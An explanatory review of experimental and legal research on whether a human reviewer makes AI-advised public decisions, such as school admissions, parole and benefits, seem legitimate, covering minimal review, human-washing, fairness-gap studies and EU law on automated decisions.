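# Public perceptions of legitimacy for decisions made with AI advice

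## What perceived legitimacy means and how it is measured

Public agencies use AI systems to help decide where the police patrol, where a refugee will live and which children get into a school. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decision-maker or the procedure has the right to decide and deserves acceptance, whether or not that belief is correct. Social scientists use experiments and surveys to study what happens to that belief when an AI system takes over part of an official's work.

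A girl applies to an oversubscribed public school that prefers applicants who seem likely to graduate, and the school rejects her. It could have made this decision in three ways and sent her parents the same letter each time. In a human-only decision, the admissions board interviews her, studies her file, estimates her chances of graduating and turns her down. In an advised decision, an AI system analyses the same file and gives the board its estimate, but the board has the final say. In an automated decision, the system's estimate determines the outcome and the board cannot change it.

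Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, presented a case like this to 1,598 people in the United States and used two versions of the advised decision. In one, the board always makes its own analysis as well. In the other, the decision will "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and the board examines only some cases itself. The board keeps its discretion in both versions. The second is an example of minimal review, in which the human keeps the final say but examines few cases, or examines them briefly.

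Minimal review raises the central question of this field, which is whether a human with the final say makes a decision seem legitimate even when that human rarely departs from the AI's advice. If so, an agency can win public acceptance by adding a reviewer who changes very little. It could also practise human-washing, using nominal human oversight to make a flawed automated process look legitimate. The girl's parents would have trouble noticing, since parents seldom know the board's override rate (the share of AI recommendations that the human changes or rejects).

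### Belief and justification

The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when its people have faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in the law (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Most experiments on AI advice measure a similar kind of belief.

Philosophers more often use "legitimacy" to mean a standard that a government can fail even if everyone believes it is legitimate. John Rawls asks whether the state's coercive power is justified. Joseph Raz asks whether an authority really holds the right to rule that it claims. His usual test is whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement, and it does not depend on whether anyone feels well treated. Lawyers tend to ask more narrowly whether the board had the power to decide and whether it followed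 the procedure that the law lays down.

People can be wrong about whether a decision or system is legitimate. Parents may accept a refusal because they wrongly assume that somebody read the file, or reject a lawful, accurate and well-supervised system because they dislike computers. But a low rating isn't always a mistake. The philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate because they rightly see the social order as unjust.

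The political theorist David Beetham argued, against Weber, that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that people believing it is legitimate is not enough. This objection applies unusually well to minimal review. Suppose the parents think a board ought to look at every child's file. A board that approves most refusals without looking fails by the parents' own standard, however content they are, because their contentment depends on not knowing. A survey that measures only contentment will not detect this failure. An experiment that tells people how seldom the board looks comes closer, but its results describe parents who are much better informed than real ones.

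### Procedural fairness and compliance

Procedural fairness is how fair people find the way a decision-maker reaches a decision, as distinct from distributive fairness, which concerns the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler, author of *Why People Obey the Law*, did much to establish the idea. Tyler and colleagues, whose work Hermstrüwer and Langenbach draw on, argue that people judge an authority partly by how it decides: whether it seems neutral, tries to be accurate and is open about its methods. People also judge it by how it treats them, above all by whether it shows them respect. Those who find the procedure fair are more inclined to see the authority as legitimate and to comply with the law, even when a decision goes against them.

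The reported link between perceived legitimacy and compliance is the practical reason to care about perceptions, but it deserves some caution. Much of the evidence comes from surveys in which people describe how law-abiding they are, and law-abiding people may think better of the courts to begin with. The evidence also comes from encounters with police officers and judges, so the link may not carry over to an admissions algorithm.

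Procedure and outcome are also hard to separate in practice. Tyler and Justin Sevier found that fair procedures raise perceived legitimacy partly because people expect them to produce more accurate results. Someone who rates an automated school decision as unfair may mean that it is cold and disrespectful, or may just expect it to pick the wrong children. Researchers therefore often ask about accuracy separately. The next section covers rival explanations for why a human's presence might matter beyond accuracy.

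### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that work for them. Vivien Schmidt and others later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, competent and accountable.

In the school case, input legitimacy depends on whether parents, or the politicians they elect, had any say in the decision to select students by likelihood of graduation. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the board and its software handle each file. Output legitimacy depends on whether the school ends up with a sensible intake. The distinction is useful because a human reviewer mostly affects throughput. If a board member carefully checks every recommendation, parents still have no say over the criterion. An AI adviser could also improve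 the results while making people feel more shut out, and a single question about "legitimacy" would not separate the two effects.

### What the questionnaires ask

Nobody can observe perceived legitimacy directly, so researchers infer it from answers on a scale. These are typical questions, adapted to the school case:

| Measure | Typical question | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | How fair is the procedure by which the board decides? | Whether the board has the right to decide |
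| Trust | How far do you trust the board, or the system, to judge applicants well? | Whether competence entitles it to the power |
| Acceptance | Do you accept the decision? | Whether people approve, or just like the result or see no way to fight it |
| Input legitimacy | Could people like you influence the process? | Whether the decisions are any good |
| Preference | Would you want this procedure in your own case? | Whether it seems right, or only better than the alternatives |

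In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and noted that researchers often use words such as perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. Biały and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean willingness to use AI. In political science it commonly means going along with a decision, which is quite different for a parent who never chose the system.

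Measures with different names can also be nearly identical. Scales for throughput legitimacy commonly measure whether people found a process fair, satisfactory and appropriate, so one paper's result on "legitimacy" and another's on "fairness" may rest on almost the same questions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, however, asked about fairness, accuracy, and whether participants would want the procedure for themselves and for the general public, but not whether the board had the right to decide. Their findings are evidence about perceived legitimacy only to the extent that Tyler's link between fairness and legitimacy holds.

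### How a vignette experiment works

Much of the evidence on AI advice comes from vignette experiments, in which people rate a short description of a case. Researchers randomly vary one feature of the description, here who makes the decision. Because each person's version is assigned at random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and attitude to computers, apart from chance differences. If their average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

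In a between-subjects design, each participant reads only one version, while in a within-subjects design, each reads and rates several. Participants who see only the automated board rate it on its own terms, much as a parent who receives a letter would, but those who see all the versions notice that this one has no human and may guess what the researchers are testing. The advantage of within-subjects designs is that they need fewer people, because each participant's ratings are compared with one another, so it doesn't matter that some people rate more generously than others.

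Hermstrüwer and Langenbach combined the two approaches. Each participant read about one arrangement, with about 400 people per arrangement, but judged it in three settings: school admissions, predictive policing and the placement of refugees. The order of the settings was random, which mattered because the average fairness rating fell from 5.05 for the first setting to 4.78 for the third. That drop is slightly larger than the gap in ratings between human and machine decisions in the same study.

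The human–AI fairness gap is the amount by which people rate a human-only decision as fairer than an automated one. Participants rated fairness on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Across the three settings, they gave the human-only decision an average of 4.89 and the automated decision 4.64, a gap of 0.25 points.

Whether 0.25 is a large gap depends on how much individual answers vary. The standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed a standard deviation of 1.55 when working out what their study could detect, which makes the gap about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who read about the human board gives the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The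 gap is real but modest, and knowing which version someone read is little help in predicting their answer. Both averages are also above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people rated the automated decision as less fair than the human board's but, on average, still on the fair side of the scale.

A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it isn't necessarily large. In a big enough sample, even a trivial difference will be significant, and a difference that isn't significant may still exist. Participants rated minimal review, in which a board mostly follows the software, at 4.84, just 0.05 below the human-only decision, and the difference was not significant. This doesn't show that people see no difference between the two. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculated that a comparison of 400 people with 400 others would need a gap of at least 0.27 points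 for a good (80%) chance of detecting it, even on a lenient test. Collecting three ratings per person helps somewhat, but the study could easily have missed a true gap of 0.1 or 0.2.

The participants came from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Men made up 63% of them, and more than three-quarters had a university degree, so they do not represent the American public. The study first circulated as a discussion paper in 2022, so people were picturing the prediction software of that time. No participant had lost a school place, and they judged a procedure without learning how any case turned out, which isolates procedural fairness but leaves out the disappointment of real applicants.

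### What the law requires of the human

Human involvement in an AI-advised decision matters a good deal under European law. Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national or EU law. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

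The ban in Article 22 applies only to "solely" automated decisions, so human involvement can take a decision outside it. The article does not specify how much involvement is needed. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under the United Kingdom's statutory provisions on *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

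Article 22 of the GDPR may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025, and a compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) would keep the article's ban and its limited exemptions. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had settled their negotiating position that month, but Parliament had not yet settled its own.

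Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that those intended for public authorities must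 comply by 2 August 2030.

Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a minimum override rate. A school board could have every power that Article 14 describes, be well aware of automation bias, and still agree with the software in 99 cases out of 100. That might mean the software is very good or that the board has stopped checking its recommendations, but parents see only that the board made a decision.

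## Why a human decision-maker might make an AI-advised decision seem legitimate

A school board that agrees with its software in 99 cases out of 100 changes very few outcomes, so it isn't obvious why its presence should reassure anyone. Daria Gritsenko, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, describes this puzzle in *Algorithmic Governance*, the entry for Gritsenko's project in the EU research database CORDIS. People see government algorithms as more legitimate when humans are present in some capacity, even though the flaws and biases of human decision-makers are well known.

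A board may rarely override the software because it practises minimal review, or because it reads every file and finds few mistakes. Suppose the software gets 10 of every 100 applications wrong, and the board catches half of the mistakes in the files it reads without adding any of its own. If it reads all 100 files, it overrides the software five times and leaves five errors. If it reads only 10 files, chosen at random, it sees one mistake on average, so it overrides the software about once in 200 applications and leaves 9.5 errors per 100.

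The five main explanations of why the human might matter lead to different expectations about these two boards. The table compares each board with one that reads every file and overrides often, on the assumption that people know how the board works.

| Explanation | Approval if the board reads every file but rarely overrides | Approval if the board reads few files |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: a second assessment catches mistakes | About the same, if people think the software is good | Lower |
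| Individual treatment: somebody considers the applicant as a person | About the same, unless the board's agreement looks mechanical | Lower |
| Accountability: there is somebody to blame or appeal to | About the same | Possibly the same, while the board keeps the final say |
| Rule of thumb: people notice the human and look no further | The same | The same |
| Suspicion of officials: human discretion lets bias in | Higher among people who expect bias | Higher among people who expect bias |

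More than one of these can be true at once, and different people may have different reasons.

### A second opinion

Two assessments seem better than one, especially if the human and the software tend to make different mistakes. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, cite earlier work in which people trusted advice from an expert and a computer together more than advice from either alone. If people want the human for accuracy, a board that reads one file in ten should get much less credit than one that reads them all. One experiment on how closely humans review decisions measured these expectations directly.

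In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) tested whether people judge a human and a machine alike when the two perform equally well, as they would if only accuracy mattered. The 179 participants, all MTurk workers in the United States, each saw ten loan applicants and a prediction of whether each would repay. Some read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions and others that a "statistical model" had. The applicants and predictions were otherwise identical. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, learned what the applicant had done, and then rated the prediction.

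The assessor judged six of the ten applicants correctly under either label and wrongly predicted that the other four, all reliable borrowers, would default. For about half of the participants, those four were two men and two women. For the rest, they were the only four women who had repaid.

At the end, participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation. They also found the model harder to understand (by 0.41 standard deviations) and were less willing to have their own bank use it (by 0.53). Since nothing else differed, the label alone caused these differences. Of the participants' comments that the researchers could classify, 25% of those about the analyst contained praise, compared with 6% of those about the model. One participant who had watched the analyst reject every woman wrote that "he/she was very fair".

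This doesn't rule out the accuracy explanation. Participants also rated the model as 0.27 standard deviations less accurate than the human, even after seeing it get the same score of six out of ten. Their belief that the human was more accurate could still explain why the human seemed fairer.

Before the first mistake, the two labels got almost the same ratings, with no difference larger than 0.13 standard deviations. After it, the gap in fairness ratings widened to 0.34. So the label seems to have affected how readily people forgave an error more than their initial opinion of the assessor. If advised decisions work the same way, a human reviewer may have little effect on perceived legitimacy until a mistake occurs.

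Mok and colleagues also found that the model's ratings fell significantly more than the analyst's when the mistakes all affected women, but not when they were evenly spread. Each of the four groups had only about 45 people, and finding one significant result and one non-significant result is weak evidence that the two differ. A bigger limitation here is that no participant judged a decision made with AI advice. The experiment measures how much the word "analyst" improves ratings when the analyst makes the predictions, and a board that signs off on a model's predictions might get less credit.

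### Being considered as a person

People may object to software because they expect it to turn personal qualities into numbers and lose the context that gives those qualities meaning. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) call this perceived reductionism in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*.

In their first study, 199 MTurk workers read that a company had promoted or laid off half of its workforce. Those who read that managers had chosen the workers rated the decision's fairness at 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 among those who read that an algorithm had chosen them. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6, but that it neglected leadership, attitude and potential. Giving the algorithm more inputs might therefore not have satisfied them.

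Telling people that the software considers such qualities did not fix the problem either. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a large private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Employees rated a "Human Resources Algorithm" as slightly less fair than a "Human Resources Team" (3.35 against 3.52), and the gap was similar whether the description mentioned leadership skills or hours worked. In another study, 197 students agreed more strongly that a performance review would "just reduce me to a number", or lose information about them, when an algorithm did the reviewing.

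The study closest to the question of minimal review had 189 participants, again from MTurk, who read about a company setting its annual bonuses. There were four versions:

- an algorithm decided alone
- an algorithm decided, and the human resources team could then adjust each bonus by up to 10%
- the team decided, with the option of considering an algorithm's recommendations
- the team decided alone

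Participants rated the two arrangements dominated by the algorithm nearly half a standard deviation less fair than the two dominated by the team. Newman and colleagues conclude that people saw the adjustable algorithm much as they saw the algorithm alone, and that fairness "requires a high level of human discretion". If they are right, an agency probably won't win people over by adding a token reviewer.

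But the study is too small to support the first half of that conclusion firmly. With about 47 people per version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two versions only if that difference was at least nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Letting the human adjust by 10% could therefore have raised approval by a fair amount without the study detecting it. Also, a team that can adjust by only 10% lacks power, whereas a board under minimal review has full power but seldom uses it. People may mind a human who isn't allowed to intervene more than one who usually doesn't, which may be why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach got a seemingly different answer, with ratings for minimal review close to those for a human-only decision.

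This explanation also overlaps with accuracy, because Newman and colleagues treat reductionism as a complaint about incomplete information. They left the other possible complaint, a lack of respect, to later research. An agency could answer the complaint about information by proving that its software judges potential as well as any board, but that proof would not address the complaint about respect.

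### Someone to answer for the decision

Parents can hold a board accountable in ways they can't with software. A board can explain its decisions, reverse them on appeal and be removed. None of this depends on how many files it usually reads, so parents might still approve of the process with minimal review, as long as the board keeps the final say and takes the blame for errors.

Legal scholars have worried that AI advice weakens the human decision-maker's accountability. The lawyer Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score, after which the defendant commits a crime. Because the record shows that the judge ignored the score, following the software is safer for the judge, who can point to the score afterwards. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more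 likely in borderline cases. Albright suspects that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation.

If so, they may have misjudged the public. Ozer and colleagues tested a scenario similar to Surden's on two representative samples of Americans, one of 923 people surveyed in June 2021 and another of 1,842. In the scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone in some versions and in others follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

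Respondents blamed a judge who received an algorithm's advice more than a judge who decided alone, by 9% of the scale when the judge agreed with the algorithm and 6% when the judge overrode it. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge. The increases in blame for the judge were small, and they were not significant when Ozer and colleagues ran a second experiment on a new sample. It is safer to conclude that AI advice made little difference to blame. Respondents' blame for the judge also did not differ significantly when the advice came from a probation officer instead of an algorithm.

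This supports the premise of the accountability explanation, because people still held the human responsible. It doesn't show that they approved of the arrangement, since someone can hold a judge fully responsible and still think the whole procedure is disgraceful. In the second experiment, there was also some evidence that respondents blamed the judge more when they thought the judge had substituted the algorithm's judgment for the judge's own. The causation could run the other way, because people who are already angry with a judge may be readier to say that the judge did this. But if seeming to give up one's judgment does attract blame, a board known to approve nearly everything is open to that blame, and the "possibly" in the table is justified.

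Someone to blame is also different from someone to appeal to, and a human who is present may be neither. In *Does the presence of human workers and mechanisms of throughput legitimacy*, Gritsenko proposes an experiment in which airport security makes passengers late for a flight, either with staff present or in a fully automated hall. The design also covers accountability, transparency and feedback, but the abstract reports no results. Such an experiment can separate the effect of accountability from the effect of human presence only if some passengers meet staff who have no power to help them.

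### A sign that people do not examine

Since parents rarely know how the board works, they may judge it by whatever is easy to see. Gritsenko's project, AGAPP (Algorithmic Governance – A Public Perspective), starts from this idea. According to the project's introduction, *Algorithmic Legitimacy*, most research assumes that people assess how well a system matches their collective norms and values. In AGAPP's Legitimation Heuristic Model, people instead judge by rules of thumb, responding to cues, which are features of the situation that are easy to notice.

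Psychologists call one version of this attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. For example, people who find it hard to judge whether an admissions system is accurate, open and properly supervised might instead ask whether a person is in charge, which they can tell from the signature on the letter. In *Bounded Rationality in Political Judgment*, a May 2026 talk, Gritsenko (2026) reported from several waves of experiments on automated border systems that citizens judge a system by easily accessible cues instead of its intricate design.

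If a human's presence is a cue of this kind, an agency can keep human review minimal without losing public approval. Human-washing would also work best under this explanation, since people would be responding to something that isn't necessarily connected to the quality of the decision.

Information about minimal review can itself be a cue. A parent who knows only that "the board" decided has one cue, but a participant in an experiment who has just read that the board usually relies on the computer has a second, fairly alarming one. The model's prediction that approval does not fall therefore applies best to people who have not been told about the board's reliance on the computer.

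Gritsenko also found that people who depend on the outcome focus on some features of the process and discount others, according to the result they want. For example, parents might care how many files the board reads if it rejected their daughter, but not if it accepted her.

Political identity can also affect whether a decision seems legitimate. Karpa and Gritsenko's *Does identity matter in legitimacy judgments on algorithmic governance?* reports a preregistered survey experiment with 2,040 people in Finland on automated systems for authorising asylum. Judgments of legitimacy depended strongly on partisan identity. Ratings dropped sharply when a design feature violated the moral expectations of the respondent's own political side, and Karpa and Gritsenko call such features "moral red flags". An average across all respondents could hide this effect completely, since a feature that reassures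 one party's voters may repel another's. The experiment is known only from a conference abstract, which gives no effect sizes or fieldwork dates. The abstract also doesn't list the features, so it is unclear whether human review was among the red flags.

People may also prefer human decision-makers because they are used to them. The abstract of Karpa and Gritsenko's *Feeling the Algorithm* describes two experiments with 3,000 UK residents, and interviews with 70 people, about systems for authorising travel. People gave lower ratings to systems that conflicted with their policy preferences, and favoured familiar arrangements regardless of their content. If familiarity explains the preference for human decision-makers, that preference should weaken as automated decisions become ordinary.

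Familiarity probably explains some, but not all, of why people see a human's decisions as fairer than an algorithm's. In a study of promotions and layoffs by Newman and colleagues, participants rated managers' decisions as much more typical than an algorithm's (67 versus 38 on a scale to 100), and people who found a process typical also tended to find it fair. But the belief that algorithms neglect personal qualities still accounted for part of the fairness gap after the researchers adjusted for typicality.

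The Legitimation Heuristic Model is harder to assess than the other explanations. Gritsenko and colleagues have presented it on project pages, in talks and in abstracts, but the only journal article CORDIS listed for the project in June 2026 was not about the model. Researchers using a theory based on cues also need to specify in advance which cues count and for whom. Otherwise almost any pattern of ratings will fit the theory, including a drop in approval when review is minimal.

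### Suspicion of officials

Some people expect human decision-makers to be biased. An admissions board, for example, may favour the children of friends or hold an accent against an applicant. A board that seldom departs from the software's advice has fewer chances to do either, so these people should be more content with minimal review than with a board that uses its discretion freely.

*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three studies with participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. In the first, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one that used an experienced human resources manager to assess candidates and one that used AI. Across the research, participants said they valued impartiality and saw AI as more capable of it than humans, but they still preferred the human. The preference reversed in the two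 later studies, with 369 and 318 people, when the researchers prompted participants to consider that the human might be biased.

People already consider software more impartial than a manager, but they seem to give impartiality little weight until something reminds them of favouritism. Their preference for a human therefore looks rather fragile, although it reversed when the researchers themselves raised the suspicion of favouritism. It is unclear how many applicants would suspect favouritism unprompted, and this probably depends on how officials have treated them before.

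Claudy and colleagues compared human with AI decision-makers, and a human who only minimally reviews AI decisions falls somewhere between the two. A low override rate may not reassure a suspicious person at all if the few overrides are favours or punishments. In Zhengzhou, China, for example, the public became angry over a Covid-19 health app after officials improperly changed particular residents' codes. Someone worried about such interference wants to know which cases the human changes, not just how many.

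If suspicion of human deciders were widespread among the groups with most reason to expect biased treatment, members of those groups should show a weaker preference for human deciders. Newman and colleagues tested this in four of their five studies, including one with 1,654 university employees, fewer than half of whom were white. The effect of replacing people with an algorithm did not differ significantly by ethnicity or gender. Ethnicity is only a rough proxy for how people expect a manager to treat them, and the effect among the employees was small, which left little room for a subgroup to show a smaller one. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people who face discrimination will generally welcome a machine in place of a human.

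## Experiments on decisions by public agencies

Most of the experiments described so far concern employers and lenders, while those in this section mainly concern public agencies. A worker who dislikes how a company sets bonuses can look for another job, but people can't choose a different agency to process their tax return or hear their parole case. The experiments on public agencies have conflicting results on several points, including whether people forgive a machine's mistakes more readily than a human's.

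### Hiring an overseer

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, ran the most detailed of these experiments, with MTurk workers in the United States. They used a factorial vignette design, in which researchers vary several features of a description independently of one another and then estimate how much each contributes to the rating. The features were:

- the decision: which potholes a city repairs, which schools get state funds, which neighbourhoods the police patrol, which health services a patient receives under Medicare or Medicaid (public insurance programmes), or which prisoners get parole
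- the data: gathered for this decision, or taken from people's online browsing
- the error rate: 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of decisions turn out to be wrong
- the governance: the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision, or tells citizens that a computer program makes it, or does neither

One group of 294 people rated decisions made by a computer program. Another group of 305 rated the same kinds of decisions made by officials, in descriptions that had no line about governance. Each participant rated 30 descriptions in about ten minutes, using a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate." The slider ran from −100 to +100, but participants did not see the numbers.

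| Who decides | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Computer program, with a professional hired to oversee it | 8.9 |
| Computer program, and citizens are told about it | −3.9 |
| Officials | −8.7 |
| Computer program, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.4 |

The overseen program had the only positive average score, nearly 18 points above the human-only decision. Part of that lead arose because some descriptions mentioned people's browsing history, which lowered scores by 22.8 points when officials used it but by only 8.3 points when a program did. If about half of the descriptions mentioned browsing data, as random assignment should produce, then without it officials would average about 3 and the overseen program about 13, a lead of 10 points on a 200-point scale.

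Having an overseer also offset much of the effect of errors on ratings. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered a program's rating by 10.8 points on average. With other features held constant, a program with an overseer was rated 11.1 points higher than one that citizens were told about, and 34.1 points higher than one with neither overseer nor notice. By these estimates, a program that is wrong 40% of the time but has an overseer seems about as legitimate as one that is wrong 10% of the time and has neither. An agency with an error-prone program could take this as a reason to hire an overseer instead of fixing the program.

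That exchange rate is only a rough guide. It assumes that an overseer adds the same amount at every error rate. The worst-rated arrangement was also unusually alarming, because participants read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight" rather than reading nothing about oversight. The comparison was also within-subjects, so participants could easily notice that the governance line mattered.

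The largest uncertainty is what participants thought the overseer did. They first read that "upon review" a certain share of decisions were incorrect, and then that the organisation hires a professional. Some may have assumed that this person would correct the errors, which would make their higher ratings reasonable. Others may have pictured someone who monitors the decisions but doesn't correct them, even when 40% are wrong. The paper's list of wordings calls the overseer a "privacy professional", a job that doesn't obviously qualify someone to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend. The experiment therefore measures the effect of announcing an overseer, since participants weren't told whether the overseer had ever changed a decision.

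The study has a clear advantage over most others because it asked about legitimacy directly. But Waldman and Martin did not define the word, and they acknowledge that people may have understood it differently. A participant could have taken "legitimate" to mean lawful, fair or correct.

Two other research projects support the same conclusion, with less detail. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran an online experiment on AI-assisted care plans in Japan, published in 2021, to test the effect of assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop". According to Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, the assurance significantly increased people's trust in the outcomes, which is not the same as perceived legitimacy, and they don't give the size of the increase. They cite the experiment, along with work by Horvath and colleagues, as evidence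 that people trust a system more when they know that humans oversee it.

In Finland, researchers tested human involvement in automated assessments of what help a family needs from child welfare services. According to the abstract of *AI in the Public Eye*, an experiment with 932 civil servants found that human involvement and disclosure of the algorithm both "considerably improved" perceived legitimacy. Civil servants are an unusual group to ask about human involvement, since the human involved would be a fellow civil servant. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment in spring 2024 with a representative sample of Finns. They expected citizens to respond to both features too, but to be more reluctant than officials to hand decisions to an algorithm and to care more about disclosure. The abstract includes no results for citizens.

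### Parole, policing and potholes

Waldman and Martin expected an overseer to help least where the stakes were highest, but they found nearly the opposite. The table shows how important a separate group of 400 people considered each decision, and how many points an overseer added compared with only telling citizens about the program.

| Decision | Importance rating | Gain from an overseer |
|---|---|---|
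| Potholes | −8 | 2.3 (not significant) |
| School funds | 42 | 8.7 |
| Police patrols | 42 | 16.8 |
| Health services | 67 | 12.7 |
| Parole | 66 | 19.0 |

Importance may explain why people don't much care whether anyone supervises the pothole software, but it doesn't explain the rest of the table very well. People considered police patrols and school funding equally important, yet the gain from having an overseer was about twice as large for the police. It was also larger for the police than for health services, which people considered much more important. The two largest gains are for the two decisions that involve the state's power to stop people or lock them up. Perhaps people want a human overseer wherever the state uses force, not just where a lot is at stake. Five decisions are too few to settle this, and they differ in other ways, such as whether the program judges a person or a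 place.

Waldman and Martin also report that when a program made the decisions, people saw the important ones as less legitimate. With the other features held constant, parole scored 13.6 points below potholes and health services 13.3 below. Most of this drop has little to do with the program, because officials' parole decisions also scored 9.8 points below their pothole decisions, and their health decisions 12.0 below. A mistake in the parole descriptions means that "the wrong prisoner remains in prison", while one in the pothole descriptions means that the city mends the wrong street. People could reasonably think that a 30% error rate is tolerable for roads but unacceptable for prisons, whoever is responsible. Only policing had a noticeably larger drop for the program, at 7.5 points compared with 2.5 for officials.

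Waldman and Martin report that the type of decision no longer made a statistically significant difference when the program had an overseer. But they give the p-values as above 0.03, and most social scientists would count anything below 0.05 as significant. It is safer to say that oversight reduced the differences between types of decision than that it removed them.

### When the decision is wrong

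Mistakes reduced the legitimacy of officials more than that of the program. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered legitimacy by 14.8 points for officials and 10.8 points for the program. Waldman and Martin suggest that people have a lingering faith in technology, so the program loses less legitimacy when it fails.

Ratings of officials fall more steeply as errors increase, but they aren't always lower than ratings of the program. If the estimates hold across the range, at an error rate of 10% officials would score about 21 and a program that citizens know about would score about 18. At an error rate of 50%, officials would score about −38 and the program about −25. People may expect more of officials and rate them more harshly when they fall short.

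*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports very different results. The experiment, conducted for RAND, an American policy research organisation, had 5,000 participants chosen to represent the US population. Each read about two decisions, and the researchers randomly assigned a human or an AI decision-maker to each decision. In the first, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant. In the second, a state agency denied unemployment benefits to an eligible applicant whose claim had been flagged as possibly fraudulent.

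In the benefits case, 70% of those who read about an AI algorithm considered the process unfair, compared with 41.5% of those who read about the agency's officials. Some of the first group had already read about an AI system rejecting the job applicant, which seems to have made them more likely to call the process unfair. Among people who had read about a human employer first, the figures were 65% and 40%, still a gap of 25 percentage points even though the mistake was identical and undeniable. The gap was wider for the job applicant (65% against 23%), where nobody could be sure that a mistake had occurred.

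In one American study people punish officials more for errors, and in another they judge the machine much more harshly. The wording probably explains much of this difference. Waldman and Martin told participants how often the decision-maker was wrong, and used the same rates for officials and programs. Treyger and colleagues described a single mistake and left people to guess whether it was typical. In the benefits case, 72% of those who read about AI agreed that the process might lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% of those who read about officials. If people assume that software errs more often, that assumption will affect the results unless the study states the error rate, which would mostly exclude it.

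That can't fully explain the difference, because Mok and colleagues also gave the human and the model the same record, and the model still lost more from its first mistake. Their participants saw particular borrowers being misjudged, and RAND's participants read about a particular person losing benefits, whereas Waldman and Martin's participants read percentages. A machine may seem more callous when people see an individual victim than when they read a percentage. None of the three studies varied how errors were presented, so this is a guess.

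In the benefits case, similar shares of the RAND participants thought the AI process (47%) and the human one (44%) might be biased against certain groups, and the difference was not significant. They complained more about accuracy and transparency. More participants called the AI process unfair than the human one, but this gap was smaller among Hispanic and non-White participants (25 percentage points) than among non-Hispanic White participants (31 points). This weakly supports the idea that people with more reason to distrust officials object less to algorithms, although both groups clearly preferred the officials.

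Treyger and colleagues then asked those who considered the decision unfair what they would do if it happened to them. In the benefits case:

| Likely to | AI decided | Officials decided |
|---|---|---|
| Take no action | 24% | 33% |
| File a complaint or appeal | 87% | 80% |
| File a lawsuit | 43% | 41% |
| Join a class action | 61% | 56% |

All of these differences except the one for lawsuits were significant. In the hiring case, the only significant difference was a greater willingness to join a class action against the AI decision (48% compared with 42%). These answers are evidence against some legal scholars' worry that people wronged by a computer's decision will give up because it's unclear whom to blame.

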